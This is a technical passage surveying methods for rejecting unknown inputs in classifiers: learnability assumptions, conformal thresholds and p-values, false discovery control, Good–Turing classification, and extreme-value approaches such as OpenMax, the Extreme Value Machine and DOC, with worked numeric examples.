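The assumption in the second row is the simplest to use. If every unknown lies more than a distance τ from every possible known input, the system can accept whatever lies within τ of a training example. Its false acceptance rate is then zero, and its false rejection rate falls as training examples fill the known region. The assumption works because it supplies the threshold, τ, for a score based on distance to the nearest training example.

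The number of examples can still be enormous. If inputs have n coordinates and the known region's diameter is below R, the proof divides the space into fewer than M = (2√n·R/τ)ⁿ cubes and shows that (M/ε)·ln(M/ε) examples keep the error below ε with probability at least 1 − ε. For R = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, that is about 155,000 examples in two dimensions and nearly 10²¹ in ten. Far fewer examples may be enough for real data, which occupy only a small part of the space, but the theorem does not guarantee this for features with hundreds of dimensions.

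Gradual change in density has a similar effect to separation. If the density of unknowns is zero throughout the known region and cannot rise abruptly outside it, few unknowns lie close to known inputs. The developer must know in advance how quickly the density can change.

A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points, so if the known inputs occupy such a region, the system can safely accept everything between known examples. Convexity is not enough if known inputs lie almost entirely on the rim of a disc, because joining any finite number of them gives a polygon that misses nearly all of the rim. If known inputs have a density, they cannot concentrate on the rim like this.

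Fang and colleagues also obtain a guarantee when the number of possible inputs is finite and the rules are flexible enough. Digital images meet the first condition, since there are 256³⁰⁷² possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, a number with about 7,400 digits. But a system that accepts only exact copies of its training images can satisfy the theorem. With enough data, every common image would appear in the training set, but with any realistic amount, the system would reject almost every new photograph.

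### Unknowns that spread evenly

A developer can instead assume that unknown inputs are spread evenly over the whole input space. Their density is then constant, so g(x) is large where known inputs are rare and small where they are common. If the only aim is to separate known from unknown inputs, the best rule is to accept inputs where the density of known inputs exceeds a threshold. The accepted region is a density level set. If the threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs, this region has the smallest volume of any that contains 95% of them, and its share of the total volume equals the false acceptance rate.

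Suppose inputs are numbers between −10 and 10 and known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The level set containing 95% of known inputs runs from −1.96 to 1.96. It covers 19.6% of this range, so it accepts 19.6% of unknowns spread evenly across it. Accepting everything above −1.645 would also keep 95% of known inputs but let through 58% of those unknowns. If the unknowns instead follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the level set accepts 83% of them.

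A theorem can still hold when the unknowns are spread somewhat unevenly. Fang and colleagues mix known and unknown inputs in equal parts and require the density of the mixture to stay between fixed limits over a region of finite size. The upper limit prevents unknowns from concentrating in a gap too narrow for the known data to reveal. Detection is then learnable if the set of candidate rules contains a perfect one for every domain and is not too complex, by a measure that extends the VC dimension to several classes. With n training examples, the gap to the best rule shrinks at a rate close to 1/√n.

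*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) treats a threshold on the density of known data as the ideal detector and shows that the largest softmax probability can disagree with it. In the paper's example, two known classes follow normal distributions centred on −2 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. An input at 5 has a softmax probability of almost 1 because it is much closer to one class than to the other. An input at 0 has a probability of only 0.5, although known inputs are about 24 times as common there as at 5. A softmax threshold would therefore reject 0 before 5, and a density threshold would do the opposite.

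One proposed score matches the density exactly if the features of each class follow a normal distribution of the same shape and the classes are equally common. Averaged over six collections of unknowns, it reduced FPR95 from 80.4% to 57.0% for a network trained on CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-10, it did worse than an existing score computed from the logits, with an FPR95 of 37.2% compared with 33.0%. A score that is ideal in theory can therefore perform worse than a simpler one when real features or unknowns don't fit the assumptions.

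Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue that very small estimation errors can also make a density model fail, even when known and unknown inputs don't overlap. For example, suppose a model correctly spreads 99.9% of its probability evenly over a known region of volume 1, but wrongly spreads the other 0.1% evenly over a region of volume 0.0001 that contains all the unknowns. The estimated density is about 1 in the known region and 10 among the unknowns, so any threshold that accepts known inputs also accepts every unknown.

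Open space risk applies the idea of volume without estimating a density. Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues introduced it in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2012). They call the region far from known training examples open space, and define the risk as

(volume accepted in open space) / (total volume accepted),

with both volumes measured inside a large ball that contains the training examples. Training then balances this risk against errors on known data. In the example with inputs between −10 and 10, let open space be everything more than 3 from the centre. Accepting everything above −1.645 gives an open space risk of 60%, while the level set gives zero. The level set still accepts most unknowns centred on 1, because they are not in open space. The measure therefore gives no protection against near unknowns, and the developer must decide where open space begins.

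### Do these assumptions fit images and text?

Separated supports are plausible for far unknowns. Fang and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits as known inputs and photographs of textures as unknowns, which differ in both content and style. They warn that near unknowns may overlap with known inputs. In one collection that Franc and colleagues used, the common newt is known and the marbled newt is unknown, and a poor photograph could show either. In text, the overlap can be exact, because a message such as "cancel it" could be a request that the system handles or one that it doesn't.

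Even clearly different images can have overlapping features, as the dogs and cats did in the earlier experiment. A distance threshold on those features cannot separate them.

Most unknowns are not spread evenly across the space of possible inputs. Images made of random pixels look like television static, and text made of random characters is gibberish. Real unknowns, such as foxes or unfamiliar requests, occupy small regions that are often close to known classes. Developers can instead assume an even spread over a network's features, but this assumption depends on how the network arranges its inputs, and known examples cannot confirm it.

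### What remains possible in practice

"Not learnable" means that no algorithm is guaranteed to approach the best rule in every domain of a family. A threshold may still perform well on the unknowns that actually arrive. In the opening example, a threshold of 2.0 is only about 2.4 percentage points worse than the best one if unknowns centre on 0, and about 2.1 points worse if they centre on 2. A developer who could justify considering only these two cases could guarantee that the threshold would be at most about 2.4 points worse than the best one.

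The theorems also concern the worst domain for each algorithm. Garov and Chaudhuri note that no adversary chooses the unknowns this way when real detectors are tested, and suggest that studying average cases could give more positive results. The lack of an adversary may help explain why detectors often work on benchmarks, but a developer still can't infer from this whether the unknowns in a particular application will resemble those in the benchmarks.

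## What can be guaranteed about known inputs?

With a separate calibration set of known inputs, developers can choose in advance how often, on average, a threshold will wrongly reject known inputs, whatever score they use. Known data alone cannot guarantee that the threshold will catch unknowns.

### Rules of thumb

Many systems use simpler rules. A common one accepts 95% of known validation examples, on the assumption that known inputs in use will score similarly. *Conditional Gaussian Distribution Learning for Open Set Recognition* (2020) uses training data instead. Its network compresses and reconstructs each image, and the threshold on reconstruction error accepts 95% of training images. Networks usually reconstruct training images better than new ones, so the false rejection rate on new images of known classes is probably above 5%.

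In *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) set the threshold at the lowest log density of any training image, plus an adjustment. They assume that known images in training and testing come from the same domain. Without the adjustment, the threshold depends on a single image and tends to fall as the training set grows. In the earlier example, where known scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the lowest of 1,000 scores is typically about −0.24, and the system would accept about 59% of the far unknowns. The lowest of 100,000 scores is typically about −1.4, and the system would accept about 92%. The adjustment could counter this, but the rule does not determine its value.

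Mahdavi and Carvalho (2024), in *Informed Decision-Making through Advancements in Open Set Recognition and Unknown Sample Detection*, set each class's threshold at the 99th percentile of the distances between its training examples and their mean. In a class with 500 training examples, the threshold depends on about the five furthest ones. The rule assumes that new inputs lie no further out than training examples do, and that each class forms a single cluster around its mean. Mahdavi and Carvalho acknowledge that the second assumption may be false.

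### An exact threshold

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn scores into decisions with a known error rate. The version for a rejection threshold has three steps:

1. Train the classifier and fix the score.
2. Compute the scores of n calibration examples and sort them from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a rank k and reject every input that scores below the k-th smallest calibration score.

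If no two scores are equal, the system rejects a fresh known input with probability exactly k/(n + 1).

The proof requires only exchangeability, which means that every order of the n calibration examples and the new input is equally likely. If no scores tie, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. It falls below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when it is among the k smallest of all n + 1, which has probability k/(n + 1). With three calibration scores and k = 1, for instance, the new score is lowest in six of the 24 possible orders, so the probability is 1/4. If scores can tie, the probability is at most k/(n + 1).

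To keep the rate at or below a target α, developers set k to α(n + 1), rounded down, where n is the number of calibration examples. With 199 examples and a target of 5%, k is 10. Because k must be at least 1, a target of 5% requires at least 19 examples and a target of 1% requires at least 99.

The "+ 1" matters when calibration data are scarce. A developer with 20 scores and a target false rejection rate of 5% might put the threshold at the second smallest score, because one score in 20 lies below it. The average false rejection rate is then 2/21, or 9.5%. *SCOPE* (2026), which describes a filter for requests outside the scope of a language model service, uses an ordinary quantile like this one and adds 1/(n + 1) to the target instead of using the "+ 1" to set the threshold. This limits the average false rejection rate to 9.8% with 20 examples and 5.1% with 1,000.

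Exchangeability holds if the calibration examples and later known inputs are independent draws from the same source. It fails if 1,000 calibration recordings come from only ten patients and the next recording comes from an eleventh, because recordings of one person resemble each other. It also fails if known inputs change after deployment, or if developers also use the calibration set to choose or adjust the score.

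### Conformal p-values

The same comparison can give each input a number instead of a yes-or-no decision. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, define it as

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below the score of x) / (n + 1).

If three of 199 calibration scores are at or below a new photograph's score, the photograph's p-value is 4/200, or 2%. Rejecting every input with a p-value of at most 5% is the same as rejecting every input that scores below the tenth smallest calibration score. The p-value is therefore the lowest target rate at which the system would reject the input.

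A p-value of 2% means that only about 2% of known inputs would score as low as this photograph, not that the photograph has a 2% chance of belonging to a known class.

### How far one calibration set can be off

The probability k/(n + 1) is an average over possible calibration sets, but a developer usually has only one. If that set happens to contain unusually high scores, the threshold is too high, and the system rejects too many known inputs for as long as it uses that threshold.

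The variation in the false rejection rate can be calculated exactly if the calibration scores are independent and continuous. For each of the n scores, the share of all known inputs that score below it is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The false rejection rate is the k-th smallest of these shares, so it follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, with mean m = k/(n + 1) and standard deviation √(m(1 − m)/(n + 2)). The table shows three calibration sets with the same average rate.

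| Calibration examples | Rank k | Average false rejection rate | Standard deviation | Chance that the real rate exceeds 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 5% | 4.8 points | 25% |
| 199 | 10 | 5% | 1.5 points | 10% |
| 1,999 | 100 | 5% | 0.5 points | under 0.1% |

The standard deviation of the real rejection rate is roughly its average divided by √k, so low targets need more data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, suggest that about 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes. In their illustration, the target is 10% and the real rate typically falls between 8% and 12%. With a target of 1%, 999 examples give k = 10 and a standard deviation of 0.3 points, nearly a third of the target. Bates and colleagues point out that even with 1,600 examples, a threshold meant to reject 1% of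 known inputs could well reject more than 1.5%.

Developers can also use the distribution to choose a range in advance. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), a robot control paper, describes a case with 1,000 calibration examples and an average false rejection rate of about 4%. The real rate then falls between 3% and 5% for about 90% of calibration sets.

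A developer who wants more certainty can lower k. With 199 examples, lowering k from 10 to 6 reduces the share of calibration sets whose real rejection rate exceeds 5% from 46% to about 6%. The average rejection rate falls to 3%, but the lower threshold accepts more unknowns. In the earlier example with normal scores, moving from the 5% to the 3% quantile raises the false acceptance rate from 9% to 13% for far unknowns and from 74% to 81% for near ones.

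*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) tested the exact rule on artificial data, using 250, 500 or 2,500 calibration examples. The score measured how close a point lay to recorded operating conditions. The observed false rejection rates were 0.6% to 1.1% for a target of 1%, 4.9% to 5.2% for a target of 5%, and 9.9% to 10.4% for a target of 10%. These rates are probably averages over the 20 repetitions, since the rates from single sets of 250 would vary much more. The system also rejected 93.6% to 99.8% of the points outside the known region, but the conformal guarantee does not cover this result, because according to the paper it "controls false exclusion only".

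### One threshold per class

A threshold that rejects 5% of known inputs overall may reject a much larger share of one class. If nine tenths of known photographs show dogs and one tenth show rabbits, the threshold could reach 5% by accepting every dog and rejecting half the rabbits.

To prevent this, developers can apply the exact rule to the calibration examples of each class separately. Each class then has its own threshold, but a new input has no label to show which one applies. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a method that tries every class. The score must measure how well the input fits one particular class, for example as the negative of its distance to that class's centre. The system keeps each class whose threshold the input reaches and answers "unknown" if it reaches none. A rabbit reaches the rabbit threshold with probability at least 95%, so the average false rejection rate for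 rabbits is at most 5%. The rabbit may also reach the cat threshold, in which case the output contains both labels.

A simpler system compares the input only with the threshold of its predicted class. Setting the rabbit threshold from rabbit photographs then guarantees nothing for rabbits, because a rabbit labelled "cat" is compared with the cat threshold. Developers can instead group the calibration examples by predicted label. The system then rejects on average at most 5% of the known inputs that the classifier labels "cat", whatever their true class. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (Kareinen et al., 2025) uses the same quantile to set each class's threshold, so developers choose only one number. On the paper's plankton images, the class-specific thresholds brought no significant gain.

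Rare classes may have too few examples for this. With 12 calibration examples, even the lowest useful threshold, set at the smallest score, gives an average false rejection rate of 1/13, or 7.7%. Staying below 5% requires accepting every input that might belong to the class. With 19 examples the average can be 5%, but the actual rate exceeds 10% for about one calibration set in seven. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier compromise that groups similar classes and puts the rare ones together. The guarantee then applies to each group but not to each class within it.

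Testing an input against every class's threshold also gives an unknown more chances to be accepted. If an unknown had a 10% chance of reaching each of ten thresholds, independently of the others, the system would accept it 65% of the time.

### Many tests at once

Requiring an input to pass thresholds on several scores can raise the false rejection rate above the target set for each score. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) describes a filter that requires an input to pass three detectors, each with a target false rejection rate of 5%, and notes that the guarantee does not extend to the three together. If the detectors reject different known inputs, the combined rate can reach 15%. Dividing the 5% equally among the three detectors would keep the combined rate at or below 5%.

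When a system tests many inputs against one threshold, all the results depend on the same calibration set. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives the distribution of the number of rejections, which is beta-binomial. If a threshold set from 199 calibration examples rejects 5% of known inputs on average, the expected number of rejections among 1,000 known inputs is 50, with a standard deviation of about 17. If the threshold's true rejection rate were exactly 5%, the standard deviation would be about 7.

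A low false rejection rate can still mean that most rejected inputs are known. If 100 out of 10,000 inputs are unknown, a system that rejects 5% of the known inputs and 60% of the unknown ones will reject 495 known inputs and 60 unknown ones, so about 89% of its rejections will be false alarms.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of known inputs among the rejected ones, counting the share as zero if the system rejects nothing. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it at a target level α by choosing the cut-off for a whole batch. It sorts the p-values of the m inputs, finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most rα/m, and rejects the r inputs with the smallest p-values. For five inputs with p-values of 0.005, 0.01, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6 and a target of 10%, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the procedure rejects the first three inputs.

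Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, the procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below the target on average over calibration sets. This holds even though the p-values are not independent. A calibration set with unusually high scores, for example, makes all of them smaller.

The same dependence invalidates Fisher's combination test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values to decide whether a batch contains any unknowns. With a very large calibration set and a batch three times its size, a test with a target false alarm rate of 5% raises a false alarm for 20.5% of batches that contain only known inputs. The rate approaches 50% for still larger batches.

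Bates and colleagues also offer adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, rather than only on average. The adjustment increases the p-values, so fewer inputs are rejected. With 1,000 calibration examples, for instance, a p-value of about 0.025 becomes 0.038.

Even without this adjustment, a conformal p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1), which makes isolated unknowns hard to catch. In a batch of 1,000 with a target of 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure rejects a single input on its own only if its p-value is at most 0.0001. That requires at least 9,999 calibration examples, however strange the input is.

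### Using classes seen only once

All these methods treat known inputs as one population and don't model where unknowns come from. In conformal Good–Turing classification, Xie and colleagues instead assume that all inputs come from one process with many classes, some so rare that they haven't appeared yet. For example, after thousands of photographs, a camera in a forest may capture a species it has never recorded, simply because that species seldom passes.

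Under this assumption, the labels contain evidence about unseen classes. If M classes have exactly one example each among n labelled examples, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input belongs to a new class is M/n. If the next input and the n labelled examples are exchangeable, the next input is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 examples. Its class is new exactly when no other example shares it, so the chance is the share of the n + 1 examples that are alone in their class, which M/n estimates.

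Suppose a dataset has n examples, and M classes appear in it only once. If a new input belongs to an unseen class, adding it to the dataset raises the number of single-example classes to M + 1. Xie and colleagues therefore use (M + 1)/(n + 1) as a p-value for the hypothesis that the class is new. For any cut-off u, the probability that the class is new and the p-value is also at or below u is at most u. With 1,999 photographs and 119 species that appear once, the p-value is 120/2,000, or 6%.

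This number is the same for every new photograph. To tell photographs apart, the method adds a score that is higher for inputs resembling classes with at least two examples. It then counts only the single-example classes whose example scores at least as high as the new input. If nine of the 119 qualify, the p-value falls to 10/2,000, or 0.5%. The new photograph looks more like a common species than 110 of the 119 single-example photographs do, which is evidence that its species is already in the data.

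The output is a set of possible labels, which may include a "joker". The joker stands for every class that has not appeared in the data, without saying which one it is. The method builds the set as follows:

1. An ordinary conformal classifier selects the plausible labels among the classes already seen.
2. A test of whether the class is new decides whether the joker can be left out. With a limit of 2%, the method adds the joker if the p-value is 6% but omits it if the p-value is 0.5%.
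3. A test of whether the class has already appeared uses the numbers of classes seen once, twice and so on. If it gives enough evidence that the class is new, and step 2 has not ruled this out, the output is the joker alone.

Each step has its own share of the permitted error. If the total is 10%, a developer might allow 7% for missing the right label among seen classes, 2% for wrongly omitting the joker and 1% for wrongly discarding all the seen labels. The set is wrong only if at least one of these errors occurs, so it is guaranteed to contain the right label, or the joker if the class is new, with probability at least 90%. The theorem requires exchangeable data and error shares fixed in advance.

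Ordinary conformal classification has no joker, a label that stands for any unseen class, so it is wrong whenever the class is new. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, half of all new inputs belong to unseen classes, so an ordinary conformal method with a target of 90% can be right at most 50% of the time.

The first experiments used artificial data with 2,000 labelled examples, and the chance of a new class ranged from about 0.6% to 43%. The ordinary method fell further below its 90% target as new classes became more common, while the new method still met it. The second experiments used photographs of 2,000 celebrities, with 2,000 to 6,000 labelled images and a target of 80%. The ordinary method missed the target when there were few labelled images, because many people in the test were new. The new method met the target throughout and used the joker less often as the number of labelled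 images grew.

The version that performed best in these experiments has no guarantee for a finite amount of data. It uses the data to divide the permitted error between the steps and adjusts the division with an estimate of how common new classes are. Without that adjustment, the method also met its targets but produced larger sets, and the theorem still does not cover it because the division still depends on the data. To make the sets smaller, the method also puts single-example classes into training, where the classifier can learn them, and reweights the calibration examples to correct for this choice.

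The method fails if the unknowns and the labelled data come from different processes. If a developer collects 1,000 photographs of each of ten animals, no class has just one example, so M is zero and the p-value is 1/10,001. The method would almost never add the joker, even if half of the photographs the classifier later received showed other animals. The same happens in open-set tests that remove whole classes, such as four of the ten handwritten digits, from a balanced dataset. Xie and colleagues distinguish their setting from outlier detection for this reason and leave changes in the distribution to future work.

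### False acceptance has no limit

None of these methods bounds the false acceptance rate. The proof of the exact threshold uses only the ranks of known scores, so it would hold even if the scores were random numbers. A system with random scores would reject 5% of known inputs and accept 95% of unknown ones.

The range can be wide with real scores. Bates and colleagues tested isolation forests on seven datasets, with outliers making up a tenth of each test set. They applied a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a target false discovery rate of 20%. The table counts an accepted outlier as a false acceptance.

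| Dataset | False discovery rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| ALOI (images of objects) | 2.5% | about 100% |
| Cover (forest types) | 9.9% | 98.8% |
| Mammography | 18.7% | 82.4% |
| Digits | 20.2% | 58.3% |
| Credit card transactions | 19.1% | 32.1% |
| KDDCup99 (network traffic) | 19.4% | 24.6% |
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 1.9% |

The false discovery rate stayed close to or below its target in every case, while the false acceptance rate ranged from 2% to about 100%. The false acceptance rate on the digits rose from 58% to 90% with the adjusted p-values.

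Conformal Good–Turing classification comes closer to a bound, because it limits how often an input belongs to a new class and the output omits the joker. But that limit is a share of all inputs, so if it is 2% and 6% of inputs belong to new classes, the method may omit the joker for up to a third of those. If 1% do, it may omit the joker for all of them and still satisfy the theorem. In the artificial data where new classes were rarest, the best-performing version never used the joker, so it missed every input from a new class.

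## Does modelling the tail of the scores give a better threshold?

A rejection threshold usually lies among the lowest scores of known inputs, where a calibration set has few examples. With 200 examples and a target false rejection rate of 1%, the exact rule from the previous section sets the threshold at the second-lowest score. Another method, from extreme value theory, is to fit a curve to the lowest scores and read the threshold off it. This can help when the target rate is too low to estimate by counting, but the curve contains no information about unknown classes.

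### What extreme value theory describes

Averages of many independent values tend to follow a normal distribution. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is a similar result for the largest of many values. If the largest of n independent draws, after shifting and rescaling, settles into a stable distribution as n grows, that distribution is of the Gumbel, Fréchet or reversed Weibull type. Reversing the signs gives the same result for the smallest value. The Weibull distribution describes smallest values that have a lower limit, such as distances, which cannot be negative. If the limit is zero, the probability that the smallest value exceeds d is

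exp(−(d/λ)^κ),

where λ sets the scale and κ sets how sharply the probability falls.

A second theorem, named after Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, covers every value beyond a cut-off. Suppose u is a low score, and y is the amount by which a lower score falls short of it. Under the same conditions, as u moves towards the bottom of the distribution, the probability that the shortfall is at most y approaches

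1 − (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

This is the generalized Pareto distribution, with scale σ and shape ξ. The shape determines how quickly the scores thin out. If ξ is negative, the scores have a lowest possible value. If ξ is zero, the distribution is exponential, and if ξ is positive, very low scores are more common.

Geng and colleagues explain that the threshold usually lies where the lowest scores for the right class overlap with the highest scores for wrong ones. *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks* (2024) describes the usual way to model this region, which is to fit a Weibull to the lower tail of right-class scores and a reversed Weibull to the upper tail of wrong-class scores.

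### Weibull curves for support vector machines

The first of these methods used support vector machines (SVMs), which draw a boundary between two groups of examples and score an input by its position relative to that boundary. Developers often turn this score into a probability with an S-shaped curve that rises with the score. An unknown far from the training data can therefore get a probability near 1.

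Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014), in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, proposed the Weibull-calibrated SVM (W-SVM), whose probabilities fall towards zero away from the training data. It treats each known class as follows:

1. An SVM trained only on that class estimates the probability that the input belongs to it. If the estimate is 0.001 or less, the system rules the class out.
2. Another SVM compares the class with the other known classes. A Weibull curve gives the probability that the score fits the class, and a reversed Weibull curve gives the probability that it doesn't fit the others.
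3. The system multiplies these two probabilities and picks the class with the largest product. If the product is below a second threshold, it answers "unknown".

Scheirer and colleagues set the first threshold to 0.001 by hand. They recommended setting the second to half the openness, which measures how many of the test classes were missing from training. Developers rarely know the openness beforehand.

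Cruz, Coleman and colleagues (2017) compared the W-SVM with an SVM that used the S-shaped curve in *Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization*. They classified network connections by type of attack and tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.3. Both systems had the same overall accuracy, 91.5%, because more than 95% of the test inputs belonged to known classes. The W-SVM did better when accuracy on unknowns was given about 7% or more of the total weight.

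Jain, Scheirer and Boult (2014), in *Multi-class Open Set Recognition Using Probability of Inclusion*, proposed a simpler version, the PI-SVM, which fits one Weibull curve per class to the lowest positive scores of the class's own examples. *Open-Set Support Vector Machines* (2016) points out that the PI-SVM can still accept an unbounded region. The SVM's score approaches a constant far from all training data. If that constant lies among the scores used to fit the curve, its probability may exceed the threshold, and the PI-SVM then accepts inputs arbitrarily far from the training data.

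### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) applied the idea to neural networks with OpenMax, which replaces the final softmax step. For each class, developers average the full list of logits over the training examples that the network classifies correctly. They then measure how far each example's logits lie from its class average and fit a Weibull curve to the largest distances.

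For a new input, the curve for a class gives F(d), the probability that a distance d from the class average is an outlier. OpenMax revises the α classes with the largest logits, multiplying the i-th largest by

1 − ((α − i)/α) · F(d).

The amounts removed add up to the logit of an extra "unknown" class, and softmax then runs over all the classes, including this one. The system rejects the input if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a further threshold. (The published formula has exp(−(d/λ)^κ) in place of F(d), which would penalize typical inputs most. The paper's text calls for the cumulative probability used here.)

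Suppose the classifier from earlier computes logits of 6 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for rabbit. Softmax gives "cat" a probability of 95%. Let α be 3, and suppose the input is so far from the cat and dog averages that F(d) is 0.9 for both. The cat logit falls to 6 × (1 − ⅔ × 0.9) = 2.4 and the dog logit to 3 × (1 − ⅓ × 0.9) = 2.1, while the rabbit logit stays at 1. The logit for "unknown" is the total subtracted from the other logits, 3.6 + 0.9 = 4.5, which gives it a probability of 80%.

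Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 images from ImageNet's 1,000 known classes, 15,000 images from other categories and 15,000 "fooling" images. The fooling images look meaningless to people but receive high softmax probabilities. OpenMax handled 4.3% more of the images correctly than softmax with its best threshold. Half of the unknowns were fooling images, which OpenMax rejected especially well, so the gain on ordinary unknown classes is less clear.

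OpenMax also needs unknown examples. Bendale and Boult suggest choosing the tail size, α and the final threshold by trying combinations on training images and a sample of unknown ones. A later method, *MetaMax*, drops the class averages and models the logits directly. Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2023) report that it outperforms OpenMax.

### The Extreme Value Machine

*The Extreme Value Machine* (Rudd, Jain and colleagues, 2015) fits a curve around every training example instead of one per class. For each example, the method finds the nearest examples of other classes, halves the distances to them and fits a Weibull curve with scale λ and shape κ to the halved distances. The probability that a new input at distance d belongs with this example is exp(−(d/λ)^κ). With λ = 2 and κ = 4, it is 94% at distance 1 and 37% at distance 2. The probability for a class is the highest given by any of its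 examples, and the system rejects the input if no class reaches the threshold.

Each class therefore accepts inputs up to roughly halfway to its nearest neighbours. In *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, Vignotto and Engelke (2018) object that this gives isolated classes too much space. If the nearest other known class is ten units away, the system accepts inputs up to about five units out, even if an unknown class lies three units away. In a simulation with three known classes and a clearly separate unknown one, the Extreme Value Machine's AUROC was only 0.853.

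Vignotto and Engelke propose two alternatives that don't use distances between classes. The simpler one measures the distance from each training example to its nearest neighbour and fits a reversed Weibull distribution to the negated distances. It rejects a new input whose nearest-neighbour distance would be too unusual for a known input. The other fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the distances from the new input to its nearest training examples, to judge whether the known region extends to that input. Their AUROCs in the same simulation were 0.999 and 0.997.

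In both alternatives, the developer chooses a false rejection rate and derives the threshold from it. For the Pareto version, Vignotto and Engelke treat each training example in turn as new and set the thresholds at empirical quantiles of the resulting scores. The thresholds are therefore ordinary quantiles, even though the scores come from a tail model.

### A simpler cut-off for text

DOC, a text classifier by Shu, Xu and Liu (2017), sets a threshold for each class without extreme value theory. Its network gives every class a separate probability between 0 and 1, so the probabilities need not add up to one. For each class, the developer takes the probabilities p that the network gives to the class's own training documents and calculates

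σ = √(average of (1 − p)²).

"DOC: Deep Open Classification of Text Documents" sets a separate threshold for each class. It takes the probabilities that the classifier gives the class's own training documents and treats them as the lower half of a normal distribution centred on 1. The threshold is 1 − 3σ or 0.5, whichever is higher, where σ is the standard deviation around 1. If half of the documents have a probability of 0.98 and the other half 0.90, σ is about 0.072 and the threshold is about 0.78.

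The developer sets two numbers by hand, the multiplier 3 and the minimum of 0.5. If the probabilities formed half of a normal distribution, about 0.3% of the training documents would fall below 1 − 3σ. Whatever the distribution, the share cannot exceed one ninth, because the squared distance from 1 averages σ² over all training documents and is more than 9σ² for each document below 1 − 3σ. New documents may score lower than training documents, so neither 0.3% nor one ninth is an upper limit on the false rejection rate in use.

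Shu and colleagues held some classes out of training and compared DOC against both a fixed threshold of 0.5 and OpenMax. The table shows macro-F1, counting "unknown" as one of the classes.

| Texts | Share of classes known | OpenMax | Fixed threshold of 0.5 | DOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 25% | 35.7% | 75.9% | 82.3% |
| Newsgroup posts | 50% | 59.9% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| Newsgroup posts | 75% | 76.2% | 87.4% | 86.2% |
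| Product reviews | 25% | 41.6% | 51.1% | 61.2% |
| Product reviews | 50% | 57.0% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Product reviews | 75% | 64.2% | 66.2% | 66.6% |

The fitted threshold helped most when most classes were unknown. On newsgroup posts with 75% of classes known, it did slightly worse than a threshold of 0.5 because it rejected more known documents. *Open-world Learning and Application to Product Classification* (2018) likewise reports that DOC's fitted threshold greatly improves rejection but may reduce performance on known classes. The comparison with OpenMax is less informative because Shu and colleagues used OpenMax's default settings, including a tail size of 20, and the two networks had different final layers.

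### How much of the data is the tail?

The theorems describe what happens as the cut-off approaches the end of a distribution, but they don't determine how many examples in a given dataset belong to the tail. The table shows how developers dealt with this and which other numbers they set.

| Method | Tail size | Other numbers to set |
|---|---|---|
| PI-SVM | 1.5 times the class's number of support vectors | probability threshold |
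| OpenMax | 20 distances per class, chosen on held-out data | number of logits to revise, probability threshold |
| Extreme Value Machine | 75 for letters, 33,998 for ImageNet, chosen by treating some known classes as unknown | probability threshold, number of examples to average over, how many redundant examples to drop |
| DOC | none, since it uses all of a class's training documents | multiplier of 3, minimum of 0.5 |

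Jain and colleagues found that using 20% of the data as the tail instead of 5% could change accuracy by 15–20%. Some models did better with the smaller tail and others with the larger one. Choosing the tail size by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data, gave unstable results.

Their alternative sets the tail size to a multiple of the number of support vectors, the training examples that determine an SVM's boundary. They found that any multiple from 1.25 to 2.5 worked well and used 1.5. In their experiments on letters, support vectors made up 33% of the data on average, ranging from 19% to 59%. If that average also holds within a single class, the rule treats about half of the class's examples as the tail, which is far from the extremes that the theorems describe.

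Rudd and colleagues met the same problem. They used 75 points for the letters, which was 0.5% of the training set, but 33,998 for ImageNet, which was about half. They call this difference surprising and suggest that high-dimensional data have many more boundary points, noting that both choices come to about 0.17 points per feature dimension per class. However, the letter data have 16 features and 15 training classes, which gives 0.31. The result is close to 0.17 only if all 26 letters are counted, including those treated as unknown. Two datasets are also too few to establish a rule.

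In their 2018 survey, Geng and colleagues concluded that extreme value theory "provides no principled means of selecting the size of tail". Later methods that used the generalized Pareto distribution still required developers to choose where the tail begins. *Deep CNN-based Multi-task Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2019) leaves both the tail size and the final threshold to the user. *C2AE* (2019) uses a standard diagnostic, the average amount by which values beyond a cut-off exceed it. For a generalized Pareto distribution, this average changes linearly with the cut-off, so developers can plot it and look for where the plot becomes straight. This replaces an arbitrary percentage with a check on the data, but with few examples the plot is noisy and developers must judge where the straight part begins.

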